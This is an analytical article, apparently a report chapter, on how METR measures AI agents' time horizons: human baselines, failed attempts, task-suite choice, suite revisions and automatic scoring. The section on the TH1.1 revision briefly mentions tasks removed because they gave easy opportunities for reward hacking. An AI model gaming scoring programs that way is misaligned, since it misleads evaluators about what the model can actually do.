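Nathan Witkin, who criticized the baselines in Transformer, cites further details from the paper that introduced HCAST. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

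The suite's 66 single-step tasks needed more precise timing, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. METR employees did these tasks in a custom web application that stopped the clock when they answered, with three or four attempts per task. For the seven machine-learning research tasks, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could and recorded eight hours as the human time for each task. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the score that agents have to match.

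### One task, several human times

The human time of a task depends on what METR does with the attempts. Suppose that four people try the same task. Three of them complete it, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8 hours. METR drops the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the others, which is 4 hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8). Other reasonable choices give other answers:

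| Choice | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 4 h |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 4 h 40 min |
| Geometric mean, as if the fourth person had finished at 8 hours | 4 h 45 min |
| Survival analysis, with the fourth attempt as "more than 8 hours" | about 5 h 20 min |
| Fastest success only | 2 h |
| Slowest success only | 8 h |
| Someone 5 to 18 times faster because they know the code | 13 to 48 min |

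Survival analysis comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Similarly, the fourth person's failed attempt shows only that they would have needed more than 8 hours. The figure in the table assumes that people's times are lognormal, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly true. If the fourth person had given up after 20 minutes, the failure would have barely changed the figure, since hardly anyone could do this task in 20 minutes.

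The arithmetic mean is higher than the geometric mean whenever people's times differ. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa puts the difference at about 25 percent on its data. The geometric mean is closer to the time of a typical baseliner, while an employer who pays many people by the hour to do such tasks would care about the arithmetic mean. If the spread between people is about the same on short and long tasks, the choice of mean changes every horizon by the same proportion. Kwa calls such conventions judgement calls and says applying them consistently mattered most.

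### Failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for dropping the failures. Estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. METR's payment scheme contributed to these failures, because a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another task.

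Excluding failed attempts makes the human times too short, which makes the horizons too short as well. The effect is strongest on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the times for those tasks and think they may be underestimates, in which case models are improving faster than METR's trend line shows.

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the tasks, distrusts the human baselines because people could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and because METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. If a task typically takes ten hours, only unusually fast people can finish it within eight, so the average time of successful attempts will be below eight hours, however long everyone else would have needed.

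### Whose time it is

Witkin's main objection is that results from about three people per task, all from one professional network, cannot be generalised to software engineers, let alone to "humans", the word METR used when it publicised the results. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times too short for the profession as a whole. Kwa's January note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. METR's times are therefore those of a fairly strong freelancer, and the horizons would be longer if they were based on an average engineer's times and shorter if they were based on an elite engineer's.

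The baseliners were also new to the code. The comparison with the maintainers of METR's own software shows how much this can matter, though it rests on only four pairs of times:

| Change to METR's code | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 |

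On issue 8, the maintainers would have asked for changes before accepting the contractor's work. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but the contractor needed an hour and a half, and the three AI models METR tried failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

Witkin concludes from these times that METR's baselines are inflated, and he expects the inflation to be worst on long tasks. He reasons that very short tasks have a minimum completion time, while someone with the right expertise might finish a long task much faster. The range of human times would then shrink, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate.

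The evidence he cites suggests, if anything, the opposite. The largest ratios in the table are for the five-minute changes and the smallest is for the 20-minute one, as one would expect if newcomers mostly need a fixed amount of extra time to find their way around. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Fixed delays like these lengthen short tasks by a larger proportion than long ones, so removing them would lower the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones and make progress look faster. But METR's evidence covers only short tasks, and on a task of several days expertise could well matter more than Witkin's critics assume.

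### Whether the pay slowed people down

Witkin also considers it bizarre to pay people by the hour when the purpose is to measure how long they take. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so he thinks the others had a financial incentive to work slowly.

The size of the bonuses makes this less clear. If a baseliner earns $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average, working an hour longer earns another $75. The bonus for being fastest is $300, and if three or four people complete the task, an average baseliner has a chance of between a quarter and a third of winning it, worth $75 to $100. Working slowly could therefore cost as much as it earns, and if other tasks are waiting, the baseliner could earn the same hourly pay on those. Someone who knew they had no chance of being fastest would have had a reason to slow down. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite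 problem, of people giving up too quickly. Nobody has measured either effect by timing the same tasks under different pay.

To check whether the choice of people affected their results, Kwa and colleagues at METR recomputed them using only baseliners whose ability they were confident in. They also recomputed them using the fastest time on each task with at least two successes, and then the slowest. They report that the results were largely robust. Transformer asked METR about Witkin's arguments and had received no comment when it published them.

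### Tasks that nobody timed

METR estimated the human time for a task when nobody had completed it under proper conditions. For the original suite, it based these estimates on how long people had taken when checking that the task worked, and on the times for similar tasks.

These estimates have become more important as the tasks have grown longer. About 29 percent of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable measurement. METR (2026) reported that it had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in the suite from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. The strongest agents pass most of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend mainly on these long ones.

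It is unknown how accurate METR's estimates are or in which direction they err. The best available check uses SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had sorted its tasks into four categories by length. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt six of the tasks. Four were from the under-15-minute category, to which the researchers had assigned a human time of 3.9 minutes, but these tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. The other two were from the one-to-four-hour category and took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

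The annotators' estimates were about eight times too short on the easy tasks and nearly right on the harder ones. The horizons differ accordingly. Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model, has a horizon of about 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's own suite. OpenAI's stronger o1 has horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. METR's staff know their own tasks well and may estimate better than the annotators did, but the six tasks show that estimation errors can vary greatly with task length.

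This also weakens one defence of METR's results, that other benchmarks show similar exponential growth. Replying to readers of his Transformer article, Witkin pointed out that annotators had guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks, so the benchmarks share METR's problems and cannot independently confirm its trend.

### Why some errors change the doubling time

If the measured human times are wrong by the same proportion on every task, the doubling time does not change. METR's graph has a logarithmic axis, so the error moves every model up or down by the same distance and the trend line keeps its slope.

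Now suppose that the error grows with the length of the task, so that

measured time = c · (true time)^γ

with γ greater than 1. The logarithm of every horizon is then multiplied by γ, apart from a constant, and the trend line is γ times as steep as it should be. The measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ. For example, if METR's times are right for one-minute tasks and twice too long for eight-hour tasks, γ is about 1.11. The 207-day doubling time of the 2025 paper should then be about 230 days.

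This correction is small because the error builds up over a very wide range of task lengths. Kwa likewise argues in the January note that, because the human times span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that depends on task length would change the long-run doubling time only slightly. He also reports that adding random errors to the human times had minimal effect.

The argument is weaker for a short part of the trend. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the observation that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for those tasks are systematically too long or too short. For example, the best agents' measured horizon might rise from one hour to five hours. If the estimates were right for the one-hour tasks but twice the true times for the five-hour tasks, METR would measure 2.3 doublings when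 only 1.3 had taken place. The true doubling time over that period would be about 75 percent longer than the measured one.

Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts much more than errors in the horizon do. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1's horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one work month, 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. AI would reach the one-month horizon only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

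### Reich's re-analysis

Witkin objects to METR's confidence intervals, which leave out all the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people because METR holds the human times fixed when it resamples tasks and runs. He believes that an interval for the human times would be enormous, and that no one could calculate it properly because the same people made several attempts and METR did not choose them at random.

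Ofir Reich did much of that calculation in November 2026, in a post under the name ErnestScribbler. He gave each task a range of possible human times instead of one exact time, to account for how few people had attempted it, the failed attempts, and METR's having to estimate some of the times. He then calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time. The post is recent and AI wrote nearly all of its code, though Reich has published the code for others to check.

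The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, and the intervals around individual horizons became only 14 percent wider. Random errors in the human times partly cancel because some times are too long and others too short. METR's intervals were also already wide because agents' performance varies so much across tasks of the same length.

Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. Reich found that if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as baseliners typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Such an error could arise if, for instance, METR's network consists of unusually fast people. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which METR originally estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes, could then be anywhere from about 2 to about 11 hours. This supports Witkin's claim that the hours on the graph are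 unreliable, but not his claim that the graph contains no information.

Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean a horizon of between six and seven hours. Kwa and colleagues had predicted an increase. It is at least as large as the difference between the two kinds of average, so the treatment of failures matters more than the choice of average.

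Reich could not test for one remaining bias. METR tried to match tasks to people's skills, and baseliners could drop a task if they got stuck, so the people who completed the hardest tasks may have been stronger than those who completed the easy ones. If so, the human times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks. This would understate recent models' horizons by a larger factor than older models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

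To test this, an analyst needs to know who made each attempt, so that they can separate the difficulty of the tasks from the skill of the people. METR's public data give only one human time per task, so Reich has asked METR for the data he needs.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) thought that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time humans take on it was relatively unlikely to push the horizons outside the published intervals, but said this was unclear.

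### Baselines for very long tasks

Better baselines would settle most of these disputes, but they are expensive. In a comment on abstractapplic's post, Kwa wrote that METR had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because creating good tasks from scratch costs so much, and that it had already spent over $150,000.

The cost rises quickly with task length. To get three successes on a 40-hour task when half of the attempts fail, METR would need about six attempts and up to 240 hours of work. At the rates it paid for HCAST, this would cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses. It would also have to find professionals who can spare a week and won't give up halfway.

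The tasks that METR added in November 2026 are much longer than the earlier ones, and Kinniment and colleagues explain in an appendix how they estimated difficulty and ran baselines. According to a METR contributor, only three of the tasks in TH2 have formal baselines. If so, the human times behind the newest and longest horizons are almost all estimates, and neither METR's earlier sensitivity checks nor Reich's analysis shows how accurate those estimates are.

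### Predicting human time from AI results

Another option is to time only some tasks and calculate the human times of the rest from how AI models perform on them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRIDGE* with an item-response model like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but for single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. From a table of which models passed which tasks, they estimated each model's ability, how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones, and each task's AI difficulty, d. The table included METR's 170 tasks and tasks from four other benchmarks, covering bug reports, machine-learning competitions, professional work and cybersecurity. It had results for only 51 percent of the combinations of model and task, but removing half of those results hardly changed the order of the tasks by difficulty.

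Next, the researchers plotted the AI difficulty (d) of METR's tasks against the logarithm of human time and fitted a straight line (R² = 0.81). Each unit of AI difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task that is three units harder takes people about 11.5 times as long. The line can be used to convert the AI difficulty of any other task to hours without timing anyone.

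Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on two benchmarks that have some data on human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' four categories and matched them better than the guesses that two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, made from the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3 percent of the predictions were between half and twice the time that the first people to solve the challenge needed. Predicted and actual times were less closely related than this suggests (R² = 0.45), which can happen when most tasks take similar times. The first solvers' time is also a different measure from METR's human time, which is an average over several people.

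With these times, Liu and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours. This is a less independent check on METR's trend than they claim, because the line that converts AI difficulty to hours comes from METR's human times. Any constant error in those times passes into BRIDGE's horizons, and any error that grows with task length also changes its doubling time.

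The case for a straight line also relies partly on METR's conclusion. Liu and colleagues assume that ability rises steadily over time, take from METR that horizons grow exponentially, and infer that ability must be proportional to the logarithm of human time. Using this result to confirm exponential growth is circular. The good fit on METR's tasks is better evidence for the straight line, but the line does not capture the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian later found between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where BRIDGE cannot reliably distinguish a 3-minute task from a 20-minute one.

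Replacing measured times with BRIDGE's would create a more basic problem. A task that AI models fail unusually often would get a long human time, whether or not it takes people long. Success rates would then fall by construction as human time rises, so nobody could use the results to check whether human time tracks difficulty for AI.

The method also cannot supply human times for the tasks where METR most needs them, the long ones that agents cannot do yet. Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because their estimated difficulty was unreliable. If every model fails a task, the results show only that it is too hard for them. For the long tasks, METR still has to either time people or estimate how long they would take.

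## Which tasks are in the suite

Even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes people, a model's time horizon would still depend on which tasks METR chose. METR assembled its first suite, TH1, from three benchmarks because no existing one suited both the weakest and the strongest models, according to the Second Thoughts newsletter article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

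| Benchmark | Tasks in TH1 | Kind of work | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | Single steps of a software developer's work | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | About a minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) | 7 | Machine-learning research problems | 8 hours |

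METR has kept most of the tasks unpublished so that AI developers cannot train on them, but it has released some examples. *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest, in which the agent must write code that processes payments and catches duplicates. The payments arrive at different times, from different time zones and in different currencies, and the rules for matching them are fuzzy. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR recorded a human time of 23 hours and 37 minutes for the task.

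This is the hardest of several versions of the payment task that METR wrote. Under METR's weighting of task families, an agent that learns the idea behind four versions of a task gets credit for two tasks. It would get credit for four if all tasks had equal weight, and for one if each family counted once. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the 228 tasks of TH1.1 belong to 79 families, so the suite provides much less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would.

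The tasks are also unevenly distributed by how long they take humans. In TH1, 66 take under a minute, 14 take between one and four hours, and 14 take eight hours or more. The short tasks make the correlation between length and success look stronger than it is for the tasks that matter now. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, removed the short tasks from METR's public data. Average success still fell at about the same rate, 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time instead of 7.2, but R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

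### A horizon belongs to an agent and a suite together

A different suite would give the same agent a different horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1 is 4 hours and 49 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose METR replaced the tasks with others that take humans just as long but suit the agent slightly better, so that it succeeds 60 percent of the time at that length. Its log-odds of success would rise by 0.405, which is also how much they fall on its TH1 curve when task length doubles. If the gain were the same at every length, the horizon would double to 9 hours and 38 minutes.

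Differences much larger than this are common between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them and 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. The comparison is rough because the three kinds of task may also differ in length. Still, a suite of mostly monitoring tasks would give these agents a far longer horizon than a suite of mostly serving-code tasks.

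Comparisons between agents on the same suite are safer, which matters when reading METR's error bars. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the latter came out 15 months later and was obviously stronger. Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, replied that the intervals are wide mainly because of uncertainty about the task suite, and that the differences between models are generally significant. He agreed that METR needs a clearer way to show this.

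### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, a critic on LessWrong pointed out that the best agents' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which TH1 has only 14 tasks. He thought it reckless to use so few tasks to draw conclusions about when AI will reach human level, the race between the United States and China, or which company is ahead.

The range from one to four hours is two doublings, so TH1 has about seven tasks per doubling there. If the tasks were spread at the same density over the whole range, an agent would need seven more passes to double its horizon. Each additional task that it passed on every run would then lengthen the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon would reach 2 hours and 12 minutes with one more task and 2 hours and 26 minutes with two. On a trend that doubles every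 seven months, each extra task would equal a month of progress. Lewis's finding that the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points of raw score implies a similar gain, about 7 percent per task.

The critic's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours. The 2025 paper still gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. By the calculation above, passing half of them would have raised the horizon to between 70 and 80 minutes. The critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If that guess is right, a company's policy on one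 subject lowered a number that people read as a measure of general ability.

The small number of tasks also makes the measure easier to game. METR keeps the tasks private, but the paper that introduced HCAST describes each one and lists them in order of length. Most of those that take between about one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could generate or buy practice problems on these subjects. The critic does not accuse anyone of doing so, but he argues that developers already have commercial reasons to train on these skills, which OpenAI has publicly named as targets for its Codex coding models. He concludes that the horizon may rise faster than ability on other work even if nobody is trying to game the measure.

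He also claimed that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method, since any new model that solves one more task will land on the line. This is wrong, as a commenter pointed out, because the line also depends on when the new model comes out. If developers had needed three years instead of a few months to build models that solved the extra tasks, the same method would have produced a much flatter line.

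Other commenters replied that the case for exponential growth does not depend on 14 tasks, because it covers six years of models and other datasets also show exponential trends. The six-year span is a good defence of the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), and the 14 tasks cover only two of those doublings. The span is a much weaker defence of claims about a single year, such as the claim that progress sped up in 2025, because the 14 tasks supply most of the evidence for that year.

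The second point does not answer the worry about training. Most of the other datasets also test coding or reasoning, which developers train for hardest, so their scores would rise too. The best test would be a suite on subjects that nobody trains for, but if many people watched it, developers would probably soon start training for those subjects.

### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

In January 2026, METR revised its suite and measured some models again, which shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. METR mostly removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

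At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Horizons could therefore change for two reasons. To separate them, METR ran some models on the old tasks with the new software:

| Model | TH1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 57 min |
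| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 119 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | 320 min |

The new tasks lengthened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by about 19 percent and o3's by about half, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. The software mattered less, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, Vivaria, perhaps because its instructions and tools suited them better. Chance can affect a horizon as much as the tasks or the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR ran it on the old tasks with the new software, although its scores with the old and new software did not differ significantly.

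The largest changes came at the two ends of the period. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. The original GPT-4's fell by 35 percent, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and a later version's fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 to 3.6. The GPT-4 figures lie in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where horizons shift easily.

Progress looks faster on TH1.1 than on TH1 because old models' horizons fell and new models' horizons rose. GPT-5 was released 29 months after the original GPT-4. Its horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on TH1, or 4.7 doublings, and 61 times GPT-4's on TH1.1, or 5.9 doublings. This gives a doubling time of about 188 days on TH1 and 148 on TH1.1. Across all models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

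METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days when the suite changed. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons for both trend lines.

The new figure of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95 percent interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR notes that the interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 keeps 155 of the old ones. A change this large from replacing only part of the suite suggests that the recent trend is less certain than the interval implies. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The 26 tasks with new human times may also have contributed.

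The seven models for which METR lists both an old and a new horizon kept the same order after the revision. The interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimate also narrowed. Its upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, mainly because the new suite had more long tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current horizons differ somewhat from those in the table.

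### The ceiling

The larger suite was soon too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and METR's estimate of its horizon, after the March correction, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it passes, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. It was clearly better than earlier models, but nobody could say by how much, or whether it was above the trend line because of a real acceleration or by chance.

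Most of the suite helps little in measuring an agent as capable as Opus 4.6. The forum post of April 2026 counts 82 tasks of under four minutes, more than a third of the total, and Opus 4.6 passed 98 percent of its runs on them. It passed 94 percent on tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. Lewis found that even rare failures on the shortest tasks change the horizon, so the post's claim that these tasks add almost no information is too strong. But they reveal little about how the agent performs on a 20-hour task.

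Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the suite can measure. METR gave an early version of it a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its graph in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks have a human time of 16 hours or more.

If an agent's success curve is as shallow as Opus 4.5's and the five longest tasks take about 22 hours each, an agent with a 30-hour horizon would pass 2.7 of them on average, and one with a 60-hour horizon would pass 3.2. Adding the 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours brings the totals to about 19 and 22 out of 31. Doubling the horizon would therefore add only about three passes, and two or three faulty or unusually easy tasks could produce the same gain. The problem is worse because most of the human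 times are estimates.

Press coverage can miss that a time horizon refers to a 50% success rate. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the Mythos result as the model completing some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, and it includes METR's warning about noise. But earlier models had already completed some tasks of that length, and showing that a model can complete some is much easier than showing that it succeeds half the time.

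METR's staff had anticipated this problem. In an informal poll about the longest horizon at the end of 2026, they gave an average probability of 68 percent that it would exceed 16 hours and 29 percent that it would exceed 32 hours. They also thought it only about 60 percent likely that METR would still be reporting a comparable number by then, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

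The April post argued that METR should add more long tasks, especially ones of 16 hours to five days, which seemed easy because METR has the money. METR and others replied that this is difficult. Collecting even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. Chan said that METR had made a suite of long tasks with Epoch AI, called MirrorCode, in which the agent rewrites existing software from scratch. It was less representative than the rest of METR's tasks, and agents had partly saturated it before it was finished. According to Epoch, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would probably take an engineer weeks.

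Even with more money, METR would find few realistic self-contained tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, because people doing real work ask colleagues questions, wait for results and change their goals along the way. As METR makes its self-contained tasks longer, they resemble real work less. One commenter regarded a typical 16-hour task as two eight-hour tasks joined together. To prevent this, METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, but this rule becomes harder to follow as tasks get longer.

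### TH2

In November 2026, METR released a new suite, TH2, with tasks estimated to take humans up to 200 hours. TH1.1 was unreliable above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update also includes more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

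TH2 can distinguish between strong agents that TH1.1 could not, but its time horizons are less certain because nearly all of its human completion times are estimates.

Kinniment and colleagues divided tasks of equal length in the new suite into cheaper and costlier ones, and agents did somewhat worse on the costlier ones. A suite with a larger share of costly tasks would therefore give shorter horizons at the same human times. METR has found that cost, like messiness, makes tasks harder for agents in a way that human time doesn't measure.

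METR has also studied cost with a separate measure, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The budget covers running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour. The agent achieves more for the money on budgets below the horizon, and the person does on budgets above it.

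METR estimated the human work behind speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each one percent gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

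Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR had seen the same pattern in earlier tests, where agents did simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew. The pattern is consistent with the weaker results on TH2's costlier tasks, but this was only one contest and the two measures differ.

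### Horizons on other suites

METR has also computed horizons on other people's tasks. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR compared nine benchmarks from different fields and found a median doubling time of about four months, ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. The median is close to the 109 days METR found on TH1 for models released since 2024. On questions about videos, task length had no clear relation to whether models succeeded, so a horizon there means little.

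METR staff have acknowledged that many of these benchmarks cover a narrower range of human completion times than METR's suite. If a benchmark's tasks take people between five minutes and an hour, models can double their horizon only three or four times before they master it, which is too few doublings to distinguish exponential growth from other kinds.

The comparison supports the claim that horizons grow quickly in many fields, but it does not support using a single number for all of them. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. How much these differences matter depends on the doubling time. A field in which agents' horizons are 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. Agents would reach today's software horizon in that field in a little over two years if the doubling time were four months, but in more than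 nine years if it were 17 months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures horizons on its own suite of cybersecurity tasks. In late 2025, it estimated that they were doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend. The results are useful confirmation of METR's findings, since the institute wrote its suite separately. But cybersecurity is already part of METR's suite and is one of the subjects that the December critic suspected developers of training on, so the results don't show whether horizons are growing as fast in fields that developers neglect.

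## Automatic scoring and success in real work

METR computes a time horizon from passes and fails, nearly all of them decided by a program. This number is informative about real work only if a pass means that the agent did what someone needed, to a standard that person would accept. Reviewers have tested this by reading the work that agents submit. Since September 2026, figures have also been available on how often agents succeed at tasks that AI companies' own researchers give them.

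### What a program can check

A scoring program compares the agent's result with something that the task's author fixed beforehand, such as the hidden text in a cybersecurity puzzle or a minimum speed in an optimisation task. The author therefore has to know what a good result looks like and tell the agent what format it should take. "Find out why the new version is losing users" cannot be such a task, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand and a good analyst might come back with a better question. This limits automatic scoring to verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. METR describes its suite as self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success.

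The restriction has practical reasons. Evaluating one model takes about a thousand runs, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Reviewers also disagree with each other and change their standards over time, which would make it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

Verifiable tasks are also the easiest for AI developers to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need to score each attempt quickly. Newsroom America credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, and adds that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A suite of verifiable tasks therefore tests agents on the kind of work where they probably improve fastest.

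### Witkin's objection

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin begins his case against the graph by questioning the realism of the tasks, using evidence from METR itself. The 2025 paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, so the agent never has to coordinate or compete. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Few punish a single mistake, partly because this would have made the human baselines more expensive. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Most of these differences make METR's tasks easier than the real work they represent.

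Witkin also points out that no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the half of the tasks rated messier in the paper. He thinks METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself says these tasks are closer to what software engineers do. He suspects that the graph would then have attracted far less attention.

The 30 percent result is weaker than it looks because it describes models from 2025 or earlier, and because success rates depend on task length. If the messier half of the tasks also contains more of the long ones, length explains part of the shortfall. But Kwa and colleagues found lower success on messier tasks of the same length, so Witkin is right that the published horizons would be shorter on a more realistic suite.

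Witkin also asks whether the agents had seen the answers. About 34 percent of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, which language models may have read in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's first suite. Of these, eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. A model may pass such a task only because it remembers it. Nobody has shown how often this happened. If it happened often, the horizons of all models would be too long, and if newer models remember more than older ones, the doubling time would also be wrong.

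METR already acknowledged in its launch post of March 2025 that the best agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the measured gains corresponded to real-world impact. METR argues in the paper that, on the current trend, agents will complete software tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade, even if the measured horizons are ten times too long. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so an error of that size would delay any given horizon by 23 months if the doubling time is seven months.

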